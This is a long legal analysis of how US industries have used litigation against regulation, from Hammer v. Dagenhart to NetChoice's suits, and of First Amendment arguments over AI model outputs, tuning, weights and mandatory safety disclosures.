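The Keating–Owen Act of 1916 was the first federal law against child labour. It barred interstate trade in goods from factories that employed children under 14, or that made 14- and 15-year-olds work at night or more than eight hours a day. David Clark, editor of a North Carolina textile trade paper, organised mill owners to fight the act in court. They hired lawyers, chose a federal judge who seemed likely to agree with them, and searched local mills for a family that would lose income under the act.

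They found Roland Dagenhart, who worked at a Charlotte cotton mill with his two sons, one under 14 and the other under 16. With a father as plaintiff, the case was about a poor family's wages rather than a mill's profits. The judge blocked the act in his district just before it took effect. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Supreme Court agreed 5–4 that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover the conditions in which people made the goods.

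Congress then taxed the profits of companies that used child labour, and the Court struck down the tax in 1922. A constitutional amendment failed because too few states ratified it. Congress restored federal limits for good with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. The Court upheld the Act unanimously in *United States v. Darby* (1941), overruling *Dagenhart*.

The mill owners' precedent lasted 23 years, which would be a very long time in the AI industry. The family benefited much less. A few years after the ruling, Reuben Dagenhart, the older son, told a reporter that all he had received was some car rides and a Coca-Cola, and that he would have been better off if his side had lost.

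### The New Deal suits and the backlash

Business challenges to President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal relied on the same narrow view of commerce. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), James Carter, the president of a coal company, sued the company to stop it from complying with a 1935 law on coal prices and labour relations. As a shareholder, he could sue without the company first having to break the law. The Court ruled for him because it considered mining, like manufacturing, a local activity. In the same term, it struck down the government's main farm programme and a New York minimum wage for women.

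Many employers assumed that the National Labor Relations Act, which protected the right to join a union, would be struck down next. A committee of lawyers from the American Liberty League, a group funded by wealthy businessmen, had declared it unconstitutional in 1935. Companies ignored the act, and dozens sued to stop the board that enforced it.

The board's lawyers answered with test cases of their own. One concerned Jones & Laughlin, a steel company that had fired union members at a Pennsylvania plant. The company owned mines, ships and railways and sent about three-quarters of its products out of the state, which made it hard to describe a strike there as a local matter. In *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* (1937), the Court upheld the act by five votes to four. It did not again hold that a federal law regulating private conduct exceeded the commerce power until 1995.

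Between *Carter* and *Jones & Laughlin*, Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states and proposed adding up to six justices to the Court. Historians still argue about whether this pressure changed the result. Justice Owen Roberts, whose vote was decisive, had privately voted to uphold a state minimum wage in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan, so the plan cannot be the whole explanation. The election might explain more. Whatever the cause, within a year the Court abandoned the doctrine that businesses had used to win a series of cases against popular laws.

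In a companion case, the Associated Press, which had fired an editor for his union work, argued that the First Amendment exempted a news agency from labour law. The Court disagreed, again by five to four, and held that publishers have no special immunity from general laws. States can still use that reasoning against AI developers who describe their products as speech.

### How advertising became protected speech

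After 1937, companies could no longer expect judges to strike down economic regulation simply because it restricted business. They needed another constitutional basis for their challenges. Free speech did not look promising, because the Supreme Court held in 1942 that the First Amendment did not protect purely commercial advertising.

A consumer group changed that by challenging a Virginia law that punished pharmacists for advertising prescription drug prices. In one part of the state, the price of the same antibiotic ranged from $1.20 to $9. The group's lawyer came from an organisation founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court struck down the ban, mainly because the public had an interest in receiving the information. Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling would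 also open the way to promoting liquor and cigarettes.

Businesses were by then organising to use the courts. In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer, had written a memorandum urging the US Chamber of Commerce to copy the litigation methods of civil rights groups and unions. He joined the Supreme Court a few months later, and the Chamber opened a litigation centre in 1977. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), an electric utility used a right that consumers had won four years earlier to challenge New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more power. Powell wrote the opinion, which struck down the ban and created the intermediate test for commercial speech.

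Rehnquist's prediction about cigarettes came true in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001). Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, an area that included around 90% of the land in its largest cities. The Court held that the ban violated the First Amendment for cigars and smokeless tobacco, and that federal law preempted it for cigarettes. The Court upheld the state's requirement that shops put tobacco products out of customers' reach.

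*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) extended the free-speech argument from advertising to data. IMS Health bought pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used its reports to plan sales visits. Vermont banned the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor agreed. IMS Health had lost challenges to similar laws in New Hampshire and Maine, but it kept suing until a different appeals court ruled in its favor. The Supreme Court then ruled against Vermont, six to three. It treated the creation and sharing of information as speech and objected that the law singled out particular speakers and a particular use. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent compared the decision to the era before 1937, when judges routinely second-guessed economic regulation.

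In *Corporate Speech and the First Amendment* (2015), Harvard law professor John Coates classified First Amendment decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts by who stood to benefit directly. He found that nearly half of the challenges by then benefited businesses and trade groups, a share that had been rising since *Virginia Pharmacy*. Coates regarded much of this as managers using the courts to escape rules at the expense of consumers and shareholders.

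The count is better evidence of who uses the First Amendment than of harm. It gives a billboard dispute as much weight as *Sorrell*, and a company's victory can also help the public, as when drugs became cheaper in Virginia.

### Tobacco warning labels

Companies have had less consistent success against laws that make them speak. In 2009 Congress required picture warnings on the top half of cigarette packs, and tobacco companies challenged the requirement in two courts. The Sixth Circuit upheld the statute in 2012 under the lenient Zauderer test. The same year, the D.C. Circuit rejected the nine images regulators had chosen, applying the stricter Central Hudson test and finding that the images were an attempt to frighten smokers rather than inform them.

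The Food and Drug Administration issued new images in 2020. A Texas judge blocked them on free speech grounds, the Fifth Circuit reversed him in 2024, and in January 2025 he blocked them again because the agency had departed from the wording in the statute. Although the companies had lost the constitutional argument in two of the three appeals courts that heard it, American cigarette packs still carried no warning images more than twelve years after the first ones should have appeared.

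### NetChoice's campaign

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, is the closest model for an AI industry campaign. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which also develop AI. Pluribus News calls it the industry's "litigator-in-chief" and reports that it had nine full-time staff and $34 million in revenue in 2022. NetChoice sued six states over online sales taxes in 2016, but the states won that dispute at the Supreme Court two years later. Its present campaign began in 2021, when it challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts.

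Florida's law was an attractive first target. It applied only to large platforms and exempted any company that owned a big theme park in the state, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida noted in its *Preliminary Injunction* (2021). The Eleventh Circuit kept most of the law on hold the next year, concluding that moderation decisions are "protected exercises of editorial judgment" (quoted in Goldman, 2022, *Big Ruling for Free Speech*). The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, and the resulting circuit split took both cases to the Supreme Court.

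*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gave the association a valuable argument but also made it harder to use. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. Kagan discussed only feeds such as Facebook's and left open whether feeds that respond solely to what users do are also protected. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the opinion but wondered in a separate one whether any human makes a protected choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

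NetChoice has already applied this reasoning to AI. When xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, NetChoice endorsed the suit and argued that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgements. That argument goes well beyond *Moody*, which concerned the display of posts written by people.

The harder part of *Moody* for challengers was its test for facial challenges, which requires them to identify everything a law covers before weighing its unconstitutional applications against the rest. NetChoice had argued mainly about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the laws might also have covered direct messages or payment apps. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes NetChoice in these cases, called the new requirement "a dizzying burden" in *Far From a Punt*.

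### Two rulings in other people's cases

On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court decided two cases that damaged NetChoice's position, although it was not a party to either. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a trade group for the adult industry challenged a Texas law that required age checks on websites where more than a third of the material was sexual content harmful to minors. Precedent suggested strict scrutiny, but the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it saw the burden on adults as incidental. It upheld the law 6–3.

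The ruling was about pornography, but courts soon applied it elsewhere. Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, quotes the Eleventh Circuit relying on the ruling to let Florida enforce age checks for social media. The technology blog Techdirt blames most of the internet industry for staying out of the case because it did not want to defend porn sites. More friend-of-the-court briefs probably would not have changed the two votes needed to reverse the result, but the episode shows how a case brought by an unpopular litigant can set the legal standard for everyone else.

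The other decision was *Trump v. CASA*, which arose from challenges to the president's order on birthright citizenship. Trial judges had blocked the order nationwide, and the Court voted six to three to limit such relief to the plaintiffs.

NetChoice's challenge to Ohio's parental consent law shows the practical effect. In April 2025 a judge blocked the law for everyone. On appeal, NetChoice did not meaningfully contest that an order should cover only its members subject to the law, according to the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026).

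*CASA* may matter less for the frontier safety laws, because their main duties fall on few companies. An injunction that covered Google and Meta would free a significant part of the regulated industry. *CASA* also limits only the reach of an injunction. If an appeals court held a disclosure duty unconstitutional in NetChoice's case, trial judges in that circuit would have to follow the precedent when a non-member sued.

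### Wins at trial, losses on appeal

*NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced the association's latest suit on 13 November 2026. By then, NetChoice's website listed 27 of its own cases since 2021. In at least 19 of them, a trial court had ruled on whether to block the law. In 15 of those, the judge blocked all or most of what NetChoice had challenged. In the other four, over laws in California, Nebraska, Tennessee and Texas, the state could enforce at least part of the law.

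NetChoice's record on appeal has been much worse since *Moody*. The table covers appeals court rulings between July 2024 and mid-November 2026. It includes a Maryland case, not among the 27, that NetChoice brought with other business groups.

| Law | Trial court | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| California design code for children's privacy and safety | Blocked in 2023 and again in 2025 | Mixed ruling in 2024; mostly against NetChoice in March 2026 |
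| Mississippi age checks | Blocked in 2024 and again in 2025 | Against NetChoice both times, in 2025 |
| California limits on personalised feeds | Mostly allowed | Mostly against NetChoice, September 2025 |
| Maryland ban on telling customers about a tax | Allowed | For NetChoice, August 2025 |
| Ohio parental consent | Struck down in 2025 | Against NetChoice, June 2026 |
| Tennessee parental consent | Allowed | Revived NetChoice's challenge, August 2026 |
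| Florida limits on teenagers' accounts | Blocked in 2025 | Against NetChoice, October 2026 |
| Georgia parental consent | Blocked in 2025 | Against NetChoice, October 2026 |

NetChoice had thus lost wholly or mostly on at least six laws and won on at least two. The Tennessee decision only gave it another chance to seek an injunction. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the Ohio ruling "an unusual setback", but that describes NetChoice's record in trial courts better than its record on appeal.

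The comparison slightly exaggerates the decline, because states choose which defeats to appeal, and in those appeals NetChoice can only keep or lose what it won. But five of the six losses undid at least part of a trial court victory, so an early injunction against an AI law would be weak evidence that courts will eventually strike down the law.

*Moody*'s test caused several of these defeats. In the Georgia case, the Eleventh Circuit said it had "learned the facial-challenge lesson the hard way", according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). NetChoice had not supplied a complete list of its members that the law covered. The Ninth Circuit was similarly impatient in the design code case, remarking that NetChoice had been in many such cases and was "presumably aware of the expectations", according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to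 Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026).

Even so, most of the injunctions delayed enforcement. Ohio's law was due to take effect in January 2024. NetChoice lost the appeal in June 2026, but MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026) reports that the state still could not enforce the law that August. For a company with a fast-changing product, two and a half years without having to comply may matter more than the final ruling.

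Suing does not always delay a law, however. In August 2025, the Supreme Court refused to stop Mississippi from enforcing its age checks, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. NetChoice (2025) cites his opinion as support for its case, and the opinion may eventually help, but the platforms had to obey the law in the meantime.

States also respond to defeats by passing new laws. A judge permanently blocked Arkansas's age verification law in March 2025, and the state soon passed two more laws about social media and children. Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026) reports that courts had put both on hold by April 2026. NetChoice had won at every stage, but it was still litigating against Arkansas three years after its first complaint there.

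### Why an association sues for its members

To sue on its members' behalf, an association must show that at least one member could sue alone, that the case fits the association's purpose, and that the court can decide it without members taking part individually. Members share the cost, and suing through an association helps keep their internal documents out of the dispute. In Ohio, the two sides agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which each can demand the other's evidence.

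That advantage has become a weakness, because *Moody* requires detailed evidence about what a law does to different services. The Ninth Circuit held in September 2025 that NetChoice could not challenge California's limits on personalised feeds on its members' behalf, since whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. Companies making such claims have to sue for themselves and open their systems to examination. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google challenged a California ban on addictive features in federal court that November.

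States have also challenged the association's standing directly. NetChoice usually argues that it can assert the rights of its members' users. Other courts have accepted this, but two of the three Sixth Circuit judges in the Ohio case did not, because they saw a conflict of interest between children and companies that profit from children's attention. The dissenting judge thought the companies' interests matched the children's, because platforms can publish only what their users are free to say. An AI trade group that invoked the right of its members' customers to receive a chatbot's answers would face the same objection, especially if the law protected those customers from the chatbot.

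### The warning label suits

NetChoice's newest cases are the most relevant to AI disclosure laws because they concern compelled speech. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies show minors notices about how social media affects their health. The judge allowed a facial challenge, refused to apply Zauderer review and found that the law failed strict scrutiny (Goldman 2025, *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional*).

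A compelled message is probably easier to challenge on its face than an age limit, because it imposes much the same burden on every company that has to display it. The same would be true of some duties in the frontier safety laws. But those laws mostly make developers describe their own assessments in their own words, whereas Colorado told platforms what to convey about a disputed medical question.

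Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit. Utah led a supporting brief for 43 states and the District of Columbia, so states with very different politics evidently want to keep the power to require warnings. Meanwhile, NetChoice filed similar suits elsewhere, including one against Minnesota in April 2026. Minnesota asked the court to dismiss that case in June (NetChoice, 2026).

In October, NetChoice challenged California's AB 56, which will require mental health warnings on social media. It argues that the state cannot force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. The New York suit, filed on 13 November, makes nearly the same argument.

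These four cases are in the Tenth, Eighth, Ninth and Second Circuits, which also cover four of the five states whose AI laws matter most here. Unless a developer challenges a disclosure requirement soon, the Ninth and Second Circuits may decide how far Zauderer review extends in a case about social media and teenagers before they rule on California's and New York's AI safety reporting requirements.

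## Free speech claims for model outputs, design choices and weights

NetChoice argues that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgement. This argument combines several claims that a court would have to separate. A developer can claim that a model's output is the developer's own speech, or that users have a right to receive the output whoever the speaker is. It can also claim that training and tuning a model are editorial choices, or that the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine its answers, are themselves speech. These claims rely on different precedents and would protect developers against different laws. If all of them fail, a law that restricts a model faces only rational basis review under the First Amendment, as a car safety law would.

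### The developer as speaker

The most direct claim is that a law punishing a company for its model's answers punishes the company for speaking. Companies have free speech rights, which the Supreme Court applied to election spending in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), and the argument goes that they can speak through software as well as through employees. A developer chooses what its model learns from and which answers to reward, so the answers are indirectly the company's own attempt to inform or entertain people.

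In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson compare the developer to a publisher who sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. The best precedent is probably *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do. But a game's designers normally write its dialogue, whereas nobody at an AI company writes a chatbot's replies.

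Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, centres his reply on that difference. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He argues that developers build models to say almost anything, including things they know nothing about or would reject. If a user asks a model for its favourite number, it could give infinitely many answers, and its makers would disagree with most of them. He compares developers to parents, who do not speak through their children. In his view, the company cannot claim the outputs as its own protected speech either, because its speech rights derive from those of the people in it. He also argues that the model cannot claim protection, because it has no constitutional rights.

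Volokh and colleagues concede that people at the company may never have seen the text, and that the argument may be too broad, since hiring and firing also affect what a company says. They think the claim is stronger when a small team carefully tunes a model to express the team's own views, but they call the general question hard and suggest that courts may not need to answer it.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes two other arguments for Salib's conclusion, which it calls the no-speech position. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that model output lacks "speech certainty", because no human speaker knows what the output says when the model produces it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that frontier models have no intent to communicate. The speech certainty test seems too strict. A newspaper's owner may not know what is in tomorrow's edition, but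 the law still treats the paper as the owner's speech.

In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) takes a middle position, that outputs are protected as long as they have a human link. He wants courts to ask how much of the training data people created and how much users' prompts shape the results. He thinks today's chatbots still pass this test. Under it, a developer that trained mainly on text from other models would have a weaker claim than one that trained on books.

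If courts accepted the claim, it would protect developers from bans on particular kinds of answers and from many lawsuits over what a chatbot says. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, notes that established exceptions such as defamation would still apply.

### The user's right to receive answers

A developer can avoid the question of who is speaking by relying on its users' rights. The Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment's protection of "speech" includes a right to hear it, and that right can exist even when the speaker has no rights. So a law that keeps a model's answers from users may violate their rights even if nobody at the company is speaking. Volokh and colleagues consider this their strongest argument.

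Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law had the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The Court struck down the law because of the addressees' rights, without relying on any right of the foreign governments that sent the material. Volokh and colleagues add that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though dead people have no constitutional rights. They imagine a state law that stops chatbots from discussing abortion or climate change, which would deprive users of arguments they might find persuasive. A court seems very unlikely to uphold such a law merely because a machine composed the text.

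*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a listener cannot turn a sound into speech, since a person can hear a tree fall without the tree having spoken. On this view, a court must still find human intention somewhere before treating a model's output as speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues instead that denying protection ignores the human agency in the exchange between user and model. A person who questions a chatbot for an hour does contribute to the conversation, but it is less clear that this makes the replies speech.

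Salib accepts that users have a right to listen but thinks it is weak. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Court recognised the academics' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had given a legitimate reason. Salib would apply the same undemanding test to limits on AI output.

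*Kleindienst* is a poor fit, however, because it was an immigration case, and the Court gives the federal government unusual freedom to decide who may enter the country. A chatbot's answer is more like the mail in *Lamont*. Salib acknowledges that some readers may see *Kleindienst* as especially friendly to regulation. His fallback argument is that if AI output is a tool that helps people speak, as a loudspeaker is, restrictions on it should face intermediate scrutiny. Volokh and colleagues also call AI a tool for speakers, but they compare it to the internet and to the cameras people use to film the police, and conclude that it deserves full protection.

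The right to listen would help AI companies challenge a law that removes answers or cuts off adults' access to a chatbot. It would help much less against a duty to publish a safety framework, because users could still receive the same answers. It also fits AI agents badly, because there may be no human listener when a model sends commands to other software.

### *Garcia* and the question it left open

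The best-known test of the listeners' argument is Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app. She sued in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had allegedly fallen in love with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in central Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech.

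In an order of 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case continue. She held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, relying partly on *Craig v. Boren*, a sex discrimination case in which a beer seller asserted the rights of young male customers. Her ruling on this point was more generous than the one the Sixth Circuit gave NetChoice a year later. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video game characters and social media, but she thought they had not explained the similarity. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas it expressed.

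Conway left open whether AI output is speech. She was ruling at a stage when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and she left the companies free to raise the question again with more evidence.

Her reasoning drew strong criticism. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thought it obvious that words strung together are speech and that the only real question was whose speech they were. He also noted that the companies may have relied on their users' rights because claiming the chatbot's words as their own would have made it harder to deny being the publisher in a later defamation case. A developer that claims free speech protection as the speaker of its model's outputs may therefore have to accept more liability for them.

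Conway had relied on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about AI moderation tools. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that Barrett was discussing the removal of other people's posts, while a chatbot produces its own replies. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, made a similar objection in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The brief supported an immediate appeal and argued that the first rulings on a new speech technology have an outsized and lasting effect.

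The lawyers who brought the case see less need to protect the technology. In Columbia Journalism Review, Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project sued on Garcia's behalf, distinguishes words from speech and argues that only speech deserves protection. The distinction is sound, because a parrot's words are not speech in the constitutional sense, but the two sides disagree about whether a chatbot is enough like a parrot for it to apply.

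No higher court resolved the question. In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal and said the case would go forward even if an appeals court reversed her (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement covered several similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

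Whatever their motives, the companies avoided an appellate precedent in a case with terrible facts, as Galanter's theory would predict. But Conway's order still stands, and plaintiffs can cite it even though no other judge has to follow it.

### Training and tuning as editing

The editorial claim is less ambitious than the claim that every answer is the developer's speech. It starts from *Moody*'s principle that choosing and arranging other people's material can be expression. Developers choose training data and tune the model to give some kinds of answers and avoid others. A law that dictates those choices may override an editorial policy. The developer has to show only that it was trying to make the model write in a certain way, not that it meant any particular sentence.

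Volokh likens training and tuning to a publisher's editorial direction, and some developers have good evidence for the comparison. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a written "constitution" with instructions on how to respond. A court could read such a document much like a newspaper's style guide. A developer that only trained its model to score well on coding tests would have less evidence of editorial direction.

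Goldman would also protect the app's design. He thinks Conway's distinction between defects and ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with a chatbot app without discussing what it does. If he is right, the free speech claim would cover much of what plaintiffs call product design, including the lack of age checks.

That breadth is the main problem with the claim. Nearly every manufacturer makes design choices, and a carmaker cannot escape safety law by calling the dashboard expressive. A developer also sees almost none of its model's answers, unlike a newspaper editor, who can read an article before printing it. A court could protect choices about messages, such as how a model discusses politics, while treating age checks and reporting tools as ordinary product features. *Moody* supports this distinction because it concerned choices about which posts to show, but many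 features would be hard to classify.

The claim would be most useful against laws that govern how models must treat opinions or groups of people, which is why it matters in xAI's suits against state laws. But, as with personalised feeds, it depends on evidence about the particular system, so a developer would probably have to let the state's lawyers examine how it tunes its model. If the developer proves that it carefully controls the model's answers, it also creates useful evidence for families who later sue over those answers.

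### Code and model weights

The last claim matters mainly to developers that publish their weights for anyone to download and run. Programmers use code to explain ideas to each other, so publishing code can be speech. Weights are also digital information, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Sorrell* that creating and sharing information is speech. On this argument, a law that forbids developers from publishing weights is a ban on publication like any other.

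The precedents mostly come from a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s, the federal government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted posting the software on the internet as exporting it. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) reviewed the main cases for a panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

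In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish his encryption algorithm as source code, the version of a program that people write and read. A divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the source code was expressive, because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. The panel took no position on object code, the translation that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the dispute became moot before it could do so. *Bernstein* is therefore not a precedent, even in the Ninth Circuit, though people still cite it as the origin of the idea that code is speech.

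The professor in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) challenged the same rules so that he could post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot. Because code also makes computers do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

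*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. But it ruled against the publisher and upheld the federal law against distributing the program. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than anything it expressed. So even the two surviving precedents that favour publishers of code gave them only this middle level of protection.

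The Third Circuit's own decision, from February 2026, is worse for AI companies. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company argued that all code is protected, but the court held that a challenger must show that the law burdens a use of the code that expresses ideas. It said that "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the First Amendment. Judge Krause borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, writing that nobody has a right to rob a bank even though doing so may be a very good way to teach someone how.

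A better-prepared challenger might still succeed after this ruling. The trial judge had invited Defense Distributed to explain what its files expressed, but the company refused to amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) therefore argues that the decision improves technology companies' chances of protection if they can persuade judges that their code is expressive. The decision is better for them than having no protection at all, but it offers less than *Junger* did.

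Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is protected without further evidence that it is expressive, and says that the appeals courts are split. New Jersey first chose not to respond (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The Court requested a response in September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The petition also raises a messy dispute over whether the case should have stayed in Texas, which makes it a less attractive way to resolve the question about code.

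None of these cases involved model weights. Weights resemble object code more than source code, because people do not write them line by line and cannot read them as text. People download them mainly to run the model. But researchers also study weights to learn how models work, and publishing the weights lets other researchers check the results. Similar evidence persuaded the *Bernstein* panel. A developer that sued over a ban on publishing weights could probably plead the expressive uses that Defense Distributed left out, but the court would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny.

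### A ban on models that help make biological weapons

Suppose a state forbids developers to release a model, either as a service or as downloadable weights, if it gives people without specialist training serious help in making a biological weapon. The state punishes developers who break this rule but doesn't require permission before release, which would raise the separate problem of prior restraint. A narrow version of the law covers only the biological agents most likely to cause mass deaths. A wider version adds a safety margin by also covering help with less dangerous organisms. The frontier safety laws contain no such ban.

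The outcomes in the table are estimates, and each row assumes that the court accepts only the claim in that row.

| Claim | Likely test | Narrow version | Wider version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speech claim succeeds | Rational basis | Upheld | Upheld |
| Output is the developer's speech | Strict scrutiny | Probably upheld | Probably struck down |
| Users may receive the output | Strict scrutiny for Volokh and colleagues; a legitimate reason for Salib | Probably upheld on either view | Depends on which view prevails |
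| Training and tuning are editorial choices | Intermediate scrutiny | Very probably upheld | Probably upheld |
| Weights are speech | No scrutiny without expressive use; otherwise probably intermediate | Very probably upheld | Probably upheld |

If the output is the developer's speech, the law restricts that speech based on its content and must survive strict scrutiny. Preventing a pandemic is clearly a compelling interest. The developer would argue that banning a whole model also blocks a huge number of harmless answers, and that the state could require a filter instead. The state has a good reply: a model with a working filter would pass the law's test. A filter is little use on downloadable weights, because a user can remove it.

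The wider version is more vulnerable. Salib thinks effective laws will need a safety margin, because a model trained to refuse one dangerous request may answer a slightly different one. In his example, a rule against help with the nerve agent VX also covers tear gas and rat poison. But strict scrutiny leaves little room for restricting safe speech as a precaution, and Salib doubts the margin would survive.

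He also worries about *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which allows the government to punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Both versions of the ban would fail that test, since the developer intends no attack and none is imminent. But a court would probably not apply the test, because *Brandenburg* concerned a speech at a Ku Klux Klan rally, and laboratory instructions do not urge anyone to do anything. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit refused to apply *Brandenburg* to a manual for contract killers, although the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help murderers, which an AI developer would not do.

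Disagreement is widest over users' right to listen. If users have the same right to a chatbot's answers as to a book, the analysis is the same as for the developer's own speech. On Salib's reading of *Kleindienst*, the state needs only a legitimate reason, so even the wider version of the restriction would survive. A student who wants help with a harmless bacterium has a real interest in the answer, so a court would have to choose between the two readings before ruling on the safety margin.

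A developer that claimed protection for its editorial choices would have to identify the editorial judgement that the law overrides, and few companies would want to argue in court that helping amateurs make pathogens reflects their values. The state would cite *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could operate because the city aimed to prevent crime, not to suppress films. The biological weapons law has a similar aim and applies regardless of the opinions a model expresses.

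The comparison with *Renton* has a weakness because the danger here comes from what a person learns by reading the output. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal ban on giving terrorist groups support, including training and expert advice. The government argued for intermediate scrutiny, but the Court applied a more demanding standard because the plaintiffs' support consisted of speech. It still upheld the ban, even for advice on peaceful methods. However, it deferred heavily to Congress and the executive on a question of national security, and a state could not count on the same deference.

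That case could also raise the level of scrutiny for weights. The program in *Corley* unlocked a DVD without anyone having to understand it, while a model that explains how to grow a pathogen works by informing a person. A court might therefore focus on the information rather than the weights, and apply *Humanitarian Law Project* instead of *Corley*. The state's position would be stronger against a model that could order the materials and run the laboratory equipment itself, because the harm would not depend on anyone reading its output.

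## Free speech claims against mandatory safety and data disclosures

The frontier safety laws mostly require developers to describe their risks and precautions, either publicly or to a state agency. These requirements are milder than a ban but easier to challenge under the First Amendment. If a state ordered developers to install an emergency shutdown control, a developer would first have to convince a court that the control involved speech. A duty to publish a report regulates speech directly, so the developer can begin by arguing about how strict the court's test should be.

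The compromise that produced California's SB 53 may have left the law more vulnerable to free speech claims, because SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required precautions such as a shutdown capability.

### The Zauderer and Central Hudson tests

In the early 1980s, the Ohio lawyer Philip Zauderer advertised for clients among women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because the information is useful to consumers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a relevant fact.

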